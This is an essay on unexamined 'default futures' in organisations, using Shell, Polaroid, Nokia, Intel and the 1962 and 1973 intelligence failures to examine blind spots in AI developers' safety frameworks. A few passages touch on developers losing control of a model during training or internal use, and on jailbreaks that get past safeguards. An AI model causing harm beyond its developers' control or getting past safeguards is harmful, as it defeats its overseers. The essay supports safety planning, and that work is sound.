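# Default futures inside AI developers and the blind spots they leave in safety planning

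## What is a default future, and what is a safety framework?

A default future is the future that an organisation's plans depend on, whether or not anyone has stated or examined it. Britain's railways are a simple example. In July 2022, the country recorded air temperatures above 40 °C for the first time. Rails reached about 62 °C, some of them bent, and operators cancelled many trains and slowed others to 60 miles an hour. Lang and Ramírez (2024), in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, trace the disruption to an implicit assumption that the climate would stay as it had been. They put the track's design limit at an air temperature of 27 °C, but an ordinary British summer can exceed that, so the figure may be a rail temperature instead. Either way, the design depended on a stable climate, even if nobody had written that down.

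A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding to what it finds. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, write these rules largely for models they have not built yet. The rules therefore depend on the future the developer expects, and they may fit badly if a different one arrives.

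A default future differs from a forecast, a goal and an official future. A forecast is an explicit claim about what will happen that people can later check, such as a meteorologist's estimate of Britain's hottest day in 2040. The climate that engineers actually lay track for is a default future, and the two can differ for years inside one organisation. Railway managers can have punctual trains as a goal, and work for them, while privately expecting to fall short. An official future is the version of the expected future that an organisation states openly, in annual reports or at product launches, and its own members may not believe it.

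### Where the idea comes from

Pierre Wack, an economist, ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981 and later helped to make scenario planning famous. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, used the word "microcosm" for the mental model within which a manager makes decisions, and "macrocosm" for the real world. Wack thought that when a decision turns out well and colleagues praise the manager's judgment, the manager's microcosm has matched the macrocosm. Companies have microcosms too. During a sabbatical year in Japan, he noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the steel market differently. They also behaved quite differently, and each was acting rationally given its own view.

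Wack summed up the view then prevailing at Shell as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". The company's planning system reflected this view. Introduced in 1965, the system covered Shell's operations worldwide, from the oil well to the petrol station, and looked six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the rest in outline. Shell's managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Wack did not think that better forecasts would solve this problem. Forecasts are right fairly often because the world often stays as it was, and he considered them dangerous for that reason, since they fail when a large change comes, which is when managers most need them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

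Later scenario planners called this idea the "official future." Nils Gilman, in an essay for The American Interest (2017), credits the term to the futurist Peter Schwartz and applies it to a group's shared and usually unstated assumptions about what will happen. Gilman writes that an official future always involves some wishful thinking, and perhaps some self-deception, but that it holds people together and gives them a basis for acting jointly. If he is right, members have reasons to defend it that are unrelated to its accuracy.

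The word "official" fits poorly with Gilman's "usually unstated". *Official future*, a note on a personal website about futures studies, uses the term more narrowly, for what an organisation puts on record. Its example is a carmaker's timeline and promotional video for self-driving cars, which may be there to please shareholders or customers. The problems begin when people mistake this public version for the future that the organisation really assumes. The narrower usage is better, mainly because official and default futures call for different evidence, and a press release that is good evidence of the first is rather poor evidence of the second.

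Lang and Ramírez, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, prefer the term "ghost scenario", meaning a set of unexamined assumptions about the world in which a strategy will play out. They compare it to the Rubin vase, a drawing in which the viewer sees either a vase or two faces but never both at once. Similarly, executives who focus on the strategy lose sight of its surroundings. A ghost scenario is a default future that nobody has examined. Many default futures are not ghost scenarios, because an organisation can write down its assumptions, debate them and still depend on them.

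### How to infer a default future from a plan

An outsider who wants to know an organisation's default future usually has to infer it from what the organisation does. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method for this in *Assumption-Based Planning*, which they developed for the US Army at the research institute RAND. They advise the analyst to look for choices. A promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality reveals little, because no army would aim for poor ones. A decision to stress offensive operations reveals more, because the army could have stressed defence, and the analyst can ask what sort of world would make offence the right choice. If nobody has stated an assumption, the analyst has to weigh the evidence for it. This includes where the plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer without it, and whether the planners failed to discuss what they would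 do if it proved wrong.

Spending is one such choice, and it is expensive to fake. According to Wack, a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. A company that ordered a refinery was therefore committing to a view of oil demand more than a decade ahead, whatever its executives said in speeches.

A rule can be read the same way. A company's rule to test a product only before sale makes sense if the company expects harm to begin once customers have the product.

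Deadlines are weaker evidence. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a goal on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. It wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get past a model's safeguards, in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than any it could then simulate. One can infer from the date that Anthropic expected the need not to become urgent before 2027. But a target date also reflects how fast staff can work, and Anthropic described this as a research problem in which it had moderate confidence. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

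Insiders can do the same exercise with better access. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes two companies that did. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed the business held. Many concerned the supply of raw materials. The British insurer Unum Limited drew its list from strategy documents, board minutes, company announcements and a survey of executives. The executives had mostly extended current trends and assumed that AI would disrupt employment moderately, an important assumption for a firm that sells benefits to employees.

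Any such list will be too long to use, because it will include assumptions as basic as the sun rising. To shorten it, Dewar and colleagues suppose that each assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and had spent heavily on preparing to do so. This assumption did not pass the test, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and its whole concept would be in serious trouble if they weren't. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls the second kind of assumption load-bearing, a term still in use for an assumption whose failure would force the plan to change.

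Some load-bearing assumptions are very safe. The dangerous ones are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers. Dewar's example is a dinner for two. The plan depends on the other person being free that evening, which is a reasonable assumption for a spouse's birthday but a shaky one for a first date. For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, Dewar recommends signposts, which are observable events that planners choose in advance to show that an assumption is failing. If the dinner is on the patio, a forecast of rain would be a signpost.

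The most important assumptions may be the ones nobody has voiced. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples they published, they judged only the implicit ones to be arguably important. This is one plan, and the team was assessing its own findings, but Dewar offers a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. When a plan succeeds, people forget the assumptions that made it work. Those assumptions become part of standard procedures and habits, and are hard to challenge because everybody accepts them.

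Naming such an assumption helps only if there is time to act on it. Late in 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the company's plans appeared to assume an unending economic boom. He was surprised, but after some thought agreed to consider one or two downturns. The market turned before the company had fully done this.

### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a change that breaks a plan's load-bearing assumption, whether or not any trend line jumps. The same event can therefore be a discontinuity for one plan but not for another. The heat of July 2022 was one for British railway track, but engineers in southern Spain would have allowed for it. Steady growth can also cause a discontinuity. Shell's studies around 1970 showed demand for oil rising until almost no spare production capacity remained, which would break the assumption that supply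 would keep up and shift the advantage from buyers to sellers. An abrupt event is not a discontinuity if no part of the plan depends on whether it happens, as with the Army having to fight without allies.

One kind of discontinuity for an AI developer occurs when a model acquires a dangerous ability that the plan does not cover, or acquires one sooner than the plan allows for. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Developers set thresholds to catch such models, so coming close to one is not in itself a discontinuity. OpenAI's decision to rewrite the rules is a better sign that some of them were no longer adequate.

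Another kind concerns where harm arises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, discusses both people who misuse a model, for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and developers who lose control of one. Safeguards at the point of release do a good deal to limit misuse by customers, but little to limit harm that a model causes during training or while the developer's own staff are using it. A plan that relied on them could therefore fail even if models became no more capable than expected.

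Governments and rivals can also disrupt a developer's plan. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. He also proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before any developer could use a markedly stronger model to improve future ones. InfoQ notes that a company that slows down on its own may lose its lead. A plan that includes a long pause therefore needs rivals to pause too, or a government to make them. A law like the one Amodei wants would also disrupt any plan that depends on uninterrupted speed.

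The kinds overlap. For example, a model that can do AI research by itself would be a change in ability, and it would also move much of the danger inside the company, where it would be developing its successors.

### How a safety framework works

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The frameworks differ a good deal, but the usual procedure is as follows, using biological weapons as an example.

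1. The developer names a danger and describes how a model could lead to it. Someone with basic scientific training, say, follows a model's advice and produces a known pathogen. Besides biological weapons, the dangers that appear most often are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Here that might be the point at which the model gives such a person significant help in making the weapon.
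3. Staff test the model, typically before release and often during training and after release as well. They may compare novices who have the model with novices who do not, or ask biologists to judge its answers. They also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test understates the danger.
4. If the model reaches the threshold or comes near it, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others restrict what users can get from it.
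5. The developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It can release the model, hold it back or, under some frameworks, stop developing it.

Not every company commits to every step. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

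### Who publishes frameworks, and why they look ahead

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR listed published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The documents change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and InfoQ reports that OpenAI released a new framework, covering a model's whole life cycle, on 18 November.

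Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary, but safety frameworks are now partly required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must define tiers of risk for each serious danger, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

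The European provision makes planning for models that do not yet exist a formal duty, but developers would have to do it anyway because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic needed more than seven months for its method of finding jailbreaks in just one set of filters. A developer that waited until it had a dangerous model before choosing a threshold would have no safeguards ready, and would be writing the rule while a finished product awaited release. Some frameworks require certain protections even earlier, while the most dangerous models are still in development. Those who set thresholds therefore have to guess which abilities will come next, in roughly what order, and how much warning they will get from tests.

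## How do companies come to share one expected future?

A default future usually builds up through ordinary management, without anyone deciding on it, as people repeat what made money before and report what their superiors hope to hear. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of technology companies that ran into trouble. At Polaroid the main cause seems to have been a belief that had been profitable for decades, and at Nokia it was fear. Intel is a useful comparison because its managers eventually gave up an expectation they had built the company on.

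### Polaroid: a belief that had always paid

Polaroid made instant cameras. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies. The company sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on the film.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is an in-depth case study of Polaroid's response to digital photography. Gavetti later described two core beliefs at the company in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Managers thought that technological breakthroughs create their own markets, and that all the money in photography comes from consumables such as film.

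Polaroid moved into digital imaging early because of its belief in technology. It had a digital imaging group by 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research and development budget on digital imaging. By 1993 the group had a working prototype of a consumer digital camera, which Gavetti considers arguably the first of its kind.

Senior managers' belief in consumables then led them to oppose the digital camera, which used no film and so would leave Polaroid with nothing to sell the customer afterwards. One manager quoted in the slides said "all the money is in the software", meaning film. The engineers in the digital group accepted the loss of film sales because they thought photography was going that way regardless. The managers won, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid did release a digital camera in 1996, for roughly $3,000 to $5,000,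 but in 1997 it still earned more than 90% of its revenue from established products. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2001.

Polaroid's managers had therefore expected digital photography, but their plans depended on the assumption that customers would keep paying for something each time they took a picture. The products managers were willing to sell were better evidence of the company's default future than its research budget, which would have misled an outsider even though spending is usually a good guide.

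The case also shows that a company can act on one expected future even when only its decision-makers share it. Polaroid employed many people who expected a different future, and it gave them a laboratory, but they had no say over the business model. Gavetti writes that in most such cases, companies largely anticipated the shift but invested in it halfheartedly, because competing properly would have gone against what top managers believed.

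### Nokia: fear and good news

At the end of 2007, about half the smartphones sold in the world were Nokias. By 2010 the company's share was 34%, while Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated what went wrong inside Nokia between 2005 and 2010. They held 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014.

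Nokia's leaders took the iPhone seriously. They knew about it roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. The chief executive raised the lack of touch screens at every executive meeting, according to a manager who worked close to him. Another leader recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned which operating system Apple was using, because Apple had spent decades developing the software behind it. Vuori and Huy conclude that mental inertia alone cannot explain Nokia's failure.

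What the leaders misjudged was Nokia itself. They believed that their own engineers would soon produce software to match Apple's, and the researchers trace this belief to a cycle of fear:

1. Top managers feared competitors and investors, so they pressed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly. They did not explain how serious the threat was. One said he could not admit publicly that Symbian, Nokia's main operating system, was no good, because he was afraid of what this would do to sales.
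2. Middle managers saw little danger from outside, but a good deal from above. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, was known for shouting at people, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off.
3. Middle managers therefore promised what their superiors asked for and kept quiet about delays. One remembered a supervisor telling him to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better.
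4. Top managers concluded that their demands were feasible, and pressed harder.

The false reports discouraged anyone from starting a six-month repair, because the next phone always seemed about to ship. One top manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, but that in conversation they were always a month or two away. Engineers kept patching Symbian for each new phone and never had time to rebuild it. When Nokia launched the N97 in 2009 to beat the iPhone, its poor quality surprised top managers. In February 2011, under a new chief executive, Nokia turned to Microsoft for its software.

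Leaders with more technical knowledge might have caught the problem. The top team had no software engineers, and one middle manager thought someone competent enough could have seen what was missing just by trying the phone.

Polaroid's leaders believed in film, but many of the people at Nokia who reported that the software was on schedule did not believe it. They were producing something like an official future for their superiors, who believed it and planned around it. This sort of default future should be easier to expose than Polaroid's because some of the staff already know better, but they have to feel safe enough to say so.

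### Budgets and hiring

Budgets can produce a shared expectation even where nobody is afraid. Suppose a phone company's sales department expects to sell between two and eight million units of a new model. The factory has to order a specific number of screens, and the finance department needs one revenue figure, so everyone settles on five million. Other departments then base their hiring and targets on this number. A manager who later doubts it must ask colleagues to revise their plans, and perhaps put their bonuses at risk. After a few months, people may well have forgotten the original range.

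This argument rests mostly on how budgets work, and the case studies support it only indirectly. One example is Shell's six-year planning system, which its managers had designed for a future much like the past. At Nokia, forecasts also served as bids for resources. A middle manager told Vuori and Huy that teams got resources by promising a product sooner, or by promising a lot, and another said that units kept their message positive for fear of being shut down. A company that allocates money this way will tend to get the most optimistic forecasts its staff are willing to make. A single budget need not do this harm if planners record the range of outcomes they considered and prepare for the ones the budget doesn't assume.

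Hiring and promotion can also narrow a company's views, even if no one intends it. Organisational psychologists describe a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition, in which people apply to organisations whose outlook they like, managers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit eventually leave.

The Nokia study offers evidence about selection. When a software manager told top managers that their schedule was impossible, they cut his responsibilities, because someone else always said yes. Top managers also wanted "new blood" with a can-do attitude. Vuori and Huy point out that this backfired, since long-serving managers tended to be less afraid and more honest about what Nokia could do. One of them, who had made important innovations and earned millions of euros, openly confronted his superiors, and they sidelined him.

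Attrition probably had less effect at Nokia, because Finland had few other technology companies of its standing. A manager who disagreed with the strategy had good reason to stay and say nothing. The same person might have resigned in a city full of competitors. Either way, the leaders would have stopped hearing the objection.

### How Intel gave up memory chips

In 1970, Intel introduced its first dynamic random access memory chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, and they were a great success. By the end of the decade, Japanese manufacturers were taking the market, and Intel's share eventually fell to 2% or 3%. Many of its top managers still thought of Intel as a memory company, according to Stanford GSB (1996), which summarises a paper by Stanford professor Robert Burgelman and Andy Grove, by then Intel's chief executive.

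Grove gave his own account in *Only the Paranoid Survive*, which SKMurphy's *Andrew Grove 1936-2016* (2022) quotes at length. Intel had been losing money on memory for some time, but could afford to while its other products sold well. In the autumn of 1984, orders dried up across the business. Managers then argued for almost a year. Some wanted to build a gigantic memory factory, while others hoped to find a technology that Japanese companies could not match.

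In mid-1985, Andy Grove asked Gordon Moore, then Intel's chairman and chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. Moore replied at once, "He would get us out of memories." Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Even then, he struggled to tell colleagues plainly that Intel should stop making memory chips, because they thought of Intel and memory as the same thing. When the sales force finally told customers, most had already found other suppliers, and some said Intel had taken a long time.

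Moore answered the question without hesitation, so he can't have learned much from it, though people often tell this story as a lesson in asking the right question. The question probably did help, and it seems to have done so by making the two men feel free to act on what they already knew. At Polaroid in 1993, the same question might have led to a different answer, because a new chief executive could have looked at the profits from film and decided to keep selling it.

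Two other differences seem more important. Intel's losses were impossible to ignore by 1985, whereas Polaroid still had income from film and Nokia was selling its older smartphones in enormous numbers. Rumelt also notes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the exit was easier for Intel because its microprocessor business was already profitable and growing.

The third is that part of the company had changed direction before its leaders did. Burgelman argues that middle managers in effect made the decision in 1983 and 1984, when they gave factory capacity to microprocessors instead of memory, and that Moore and Grove endorsed it afterwards. He and Grove recommend that companies send resources to the products that are thriving, and put the burden of proof on any manager who wants to give up immediate profit for "strategic reasons". This rule can change a company's direction while its leaders still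 believe in the old one. It would not have saved Polaroid, because film was the profitable product and the rule would have favoured it.

Intel's middle managers were also able to report bad news. Those returning from Japan gave the earliest hints of trouble when they said that people there seemed to regard them with derision. Burgelman and Grove advise leaders to listen to middle managers and sales staff, who are the first to encounter what is happening outside the company. Nokia's middle managers were too frightened to report bad news.

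Nokia's later history supports the point about fear. In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) studied how the company moved from mobile phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. The research drew on 120 interviews, according to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018). The board set new norms for how it and top managers talked to each other, and asked for many options instead of a single line of thought. It also nudged managers towards data that conflicted with their gut feelings. However, the phone business was by then in serious difficulty, so Nokia, like Intel, had some help from bad results.

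### Could the causes be more ordinary?

Polaroid's costs alone might explain its behaviour, whatever its managers believed. The company depended on high margins from film, and cameras sold without film might not have paid for its laboratories and staff. On this view, the managers who said that the money was in film were describing the company's accounts correctly. This explanation is hard to rule out because nobody can now say what a Polaroid digital camera would have earned if it had gone on sale in 1993.

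Another possible explanation is a lack of skills. Davies judges that Polaroid was good at developing digital technology but failed at turning it into products, and the three years between the prototype and the 1996 camera fit this view. Nokia was similarly weak in software, and its top managers knew that a new operating system would take years. Honest reports would not have closed the gap with Apple, but they might have led Nokia to change course sooner. Samsung was not especially strong in software either, and it prospered by using Google's Android operating system. Nokia's leaders knew they could buy software from outside, but one called that alternative "horrible" and said this was a reason they had believed their own engineers' promises. A lack of skills therefore explains much of why Nokia fell behind, and the false reports help explain why it did not change course until 2011.

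Managers may also have understood the risk and accepted it. Steven Sasson, who built the first prototype digital camera at Kodak, remembers managers telling him it was cute but not to tell anyone about it. Imperial College London's *Why 'good' management can hinder innovation in large organisations* presents such reluctance as understandable, since few managers want to fund a product that could destroy one that is selling well. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that other accounts have tended to blame inertia and to portray Kodak as a company that underestimated the likelihood of technological change. *The Polaroid Promise*, a historical paper based on archives and interviews with former employees, questions the similar claim that Polaroid went bankrupt simply because its executives lacked foresight.

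These explanations can all be partly right. Film was so profitable that it was reasonable to believe in it, and that belief then influenced which skills Polaroid acquired. But the explanations call for different remedies. An exercise that brings hidden assumptions into the open could help managers who have never noticed that their company depends on film, but it would do little for managers who know this and have decided to take the profits while they last.

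### What people can tell researchers afterwards

Most of this evidence depends on memory, and people who know how a story ended tend to remember the ending as more predictable than it was. The Polaroid study is less exposed to this problem because Tripsas and Gavetti published it the year before the bankruptcy. Grove's account is more exposed because he was a successful executive describing his own best-known decision about a decade later.

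Vuori and Huy took unusual care with their evidence. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and pressed them for specific occasions instead of general impressions. They also checked the interviews against internal emails and slides, and against documents from the period, including personal notes two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007 and a 2007 consultant's report that described a lack of courage at Nokia. Their evidence makes it very likely that fear was common and that bad news often failed to reach the top.

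It is less certain how much the fear mattered. The researchers sent a summary of their findings to 331 managers and invited them to disagree. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. That is encouraging, but managers who recognised the story may have been more likely to reply. The explanation also suits everyone who gave it, because middle managers could blame their bosses for scaring them and top managers could blame their staff for misleading them.

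A single company can't show whether fear generally leads to failure. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs was notorious for frightening managers at Apple, which beat Nokia. They suggest that Jobs knew the technology too well for anyone to mislead him. This may be correct, but it rests on one comparison made after both outcomes were clear. They also say that fear was not the only cause of Nokia's decline.

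### Which of these mechanisms would affect an AI developer?

Defending an old product is the cause least likely to apply to AI developers. They replace their own models every few months and expect to, so they have no equivalent of Polaroid's film to protect. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because its parent company makes much of its money from search advertising, which AI could disrupt.

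Past success probably helps explain why AI developers share one expected future. For years, they have trained larger models with more computing power and got more capable models. Many of their senior staff built careers on expecting this. The expectation has served them well and may continue to. The danger is in related assumptions, such as the idea that safety methods which worked on the last model will work on the next. Each uneventful release increases confidence in such assumptions, even if they are wrong.

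Planning around a single forecast probably contributes as well. A developer has to arrange computing power long before it knows what a model will be able to do, and it has to estimate future revenue to plan how to pay for the computing power. Once it has made these commitments, a plan that includes a long delay becomes hard even to discuss.

The effect of fear is harder to judge. Leaders of AI developers often understand the technology, as Amodei, a former researcher, does. They can also use a new model themselves, so a team could not hide for two years that its model was bad at writing software. Vuori and Huy expect fear to do less harm where leaders can easily observe the product. But leaders can't learn by chatting with a model whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or whether testers found everything it could do. They depend on their staff to tell them, much as Nokia's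 leaders did.

There is some evidence that people at AI developers have had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling departing employees' shares. He said OpenAI had never used the provision and it should not have been in the documents. The documents concerned criticism by people who had left, so they are weak evidence about what current staff told their managers.

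AI researchers can also leave to work for a competitor, which Nokia's managers mostly could not do. This should make them less afraid to speak up, although holding shares they can't yet sell may make them more afraid. It should also strengthen selection, because researchers who disagree with their company can leave more easily. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction. Such departures may widen the range of views across the industry while narrowing it within each company.

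AI developers may differ from Intel most in how quickly they get feedback. Intel's memory business lost money quarter after quarter, until even people who identified with it could see that the business had failed. Vuori and Huy similarly note that staff on flight decks and in emergency wards have a strong reason to report honestly, because a false report has immediate consequences. An AI developer quickly learns whether customers like its models, but it may not discover a mistaken assumption about a rare and catastrophic risk until the harm has occurred.

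## Why did intelligence services dismiss warnings that proved right?

Intelligence services get extremely slow feedback on their reasoning. An analyst who expects no attack this week will nearly always be right, and may not learn for years that one of the reasons for expecting none was false. But when an attack surprises a government, an inquiry with access to secret files often follows, so outsiders can learn more about these mistakes than about most mistakes in companies. The inquiries usually find that somebody had reported signs of the attack beforehand.

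Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, explained why such signs are hard to use. In a 1965 article, which appears in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967), she defined a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention to act. Noise is the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence that surrounds the signal and points the wrong way.

Wohlstetter's main example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American cryptographers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and the US Navy was tracking Japanese ships by their radio call signs. Japan changed the call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the Navy had not identified the new ones by the time of the attack. The change was a signal, but other signs suggested that Japan would strike south or into Siberia. According to the publisher's account of her book *Pearl Harbor*, several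 agencies held parts of the evidence, but nobody had put them together. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials concentrated on a few familiar dangers.

Analysts can't tell for certain which reports are signals until they know what happened. Before then, they have to sort reports partly by what they expect, so a default future can affect which warnings get through.

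### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began sending far more military supplies to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), issued on 19 September, American intelligence agencies jointly wrote that they thought the Soviets wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. They wrote that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything it had tried. A summary cabled the day before, later published as the State Department's *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, judged missiles unlikely without "a radical change in Soviet policy not presently indicated".

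On 14 October, a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the September judgment among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence history.

The analysts had little evidence against their belief when they wrote the estimate. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for it, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He says that the CIA's inspector general went back through the reports and found only eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September.

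The best-known dissenter was John McCone, the director of the CIA, who reasoned from what the Soviets stood to gain. He was on his honeymoon in France when the estimate came out, and on 20 September he cabled that a missile base would give Moscow so much bargaining power elsewhere that it "might take an unexpected risk" to get one. The published cable is headed *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, but a CIA document list (1992) shows that he sent it.

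Analysts had two reasons to discount reports of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The first was that earlier reports had been wrong. Munson and Southard led two CIA groups that spent a year reconstructing the episode, and they describe their findings in *Two Witnesses for the Defense*. The agency had received more than 200 such reports before January 1962, months before any strategic missiles arrived. Aerial photographs had repeatedly contradicted people on the ground, and one informant's missile "base" turned out to be a resort area. Munson and Southard concluded that an analyst could not have picked out the few good reports without other evidence to check them against. They make a persuasive case that ignoring any one report was reasonable.

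The other reason was that the analysts assumed Moscow would not take such a risk. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts thought they knew how furious Americans were about Castro. Kent later wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He added that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had made one, since he had to withdraw the missiles within weeks.

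Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observes that this argument depended on Moscow's understanding how Americans felt, and that nothing in Kent's account suggests anyone tested this assumption. The estimate relied on its first conclusion, that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke American intervention. But Khrushchev calculated that once the missiles were working, the United States would not dare to act. Smith also notes that Khrushchev's main motive appears to have been fear of losing Cuba to an invasion. The analysts had roughly understood his aim but misjudged how much he would risk to achieve it.

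In a February 1963 report, reproduced in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, a board of outside advisers to the president, chaired by James Killian, attributed the mistaken estimate to too little intelligence from Cuba, too rigid a belief that the Soviets would not take the risk, and too little imagination in reading the few signs there were. The body of the estimate had included a warning that the possibility of missiles needed careful examination, but the conclusions left it out. The board listed 35 signs that had been available between May and October. It complained that nobody had regularly compiled such signs for the president and his advisers, who therefore never saw what they meant together.

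McCone accepted part of this criticism. He told the president that analysts had been so sure the Soviets would avoid a confrontation that they were inclined to dismiss evidence to the contrary. But he added that of the about 3,500 reports from agents and refugees his staff had reviewed, only eight looked valid even in retrospect.

Some of the causes had little to do with belief. After Taiwan lost a U-2 over China on 8 September, American officials became more nervous about flying over Cuba. The secretary of state objected to a long flight that the CIA proposed two days later, so the agency split it into four. Bad weather then caused delays, and the next successful flight was on 26 September. The CIA's inspector general also listed a ban on publishing intelligence about offensive weapons in Cuba without the president's permission, except in his daily briefing. The ban began on 6 September.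 CIA reviewers thought it had the effect of "prolonging this skepticism until the eleventh hour", because analysts who might have changed their minds did not see the new reports.

The system corrected itself, but late. Munson and Southard write that more precise reports from Cuba after mid-September led officials to resume thorough photography, and the first flight afterward found the missiles.

### Israel's "Concept", 1973

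Before October 1973, Israel's military intelligence branch relied on a belief known as the Concept, which held that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israel had good evidence for this, including documents from Ashraf Marwan, a well-connected Egyptian who was passing it secrets. The Concept described Egyptian policy fairly accurately until late 1972, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had.

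By early October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian troops had massed near the ceasefire lines. King Hussein of Jordan had secretly visited Israel on 25 September and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise could be a cover for war. On 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

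Military intelligence had an explanation for most of this. Egypt had held large exercises before. Syria might have been bracing for an Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen of its aircraft on 13 September. Siman-Tov's papers were not passed on to headquarters by his superior. The evacuation of the families was harder to explain, and it helped persuade the chief of staff to put the regular army on high alert on 5 October. But military intelligence still rated war as unlikely that day. The government did not start calling up most of its reserves until the following morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon.

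A false alarm had strengthened the Concept. Egypt had seemed ready to attack in the spring, and Israel had taken expensive precautions. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely, and no war came.

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept after the evidence no longer supported it. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army, without a sound basis, that he could give enough warning of an attack to call up the reserves. It recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, and having more than one organisation assess the danger of war. Military intelligence also set up a small devil's advocate unit to argue against prevailing views.

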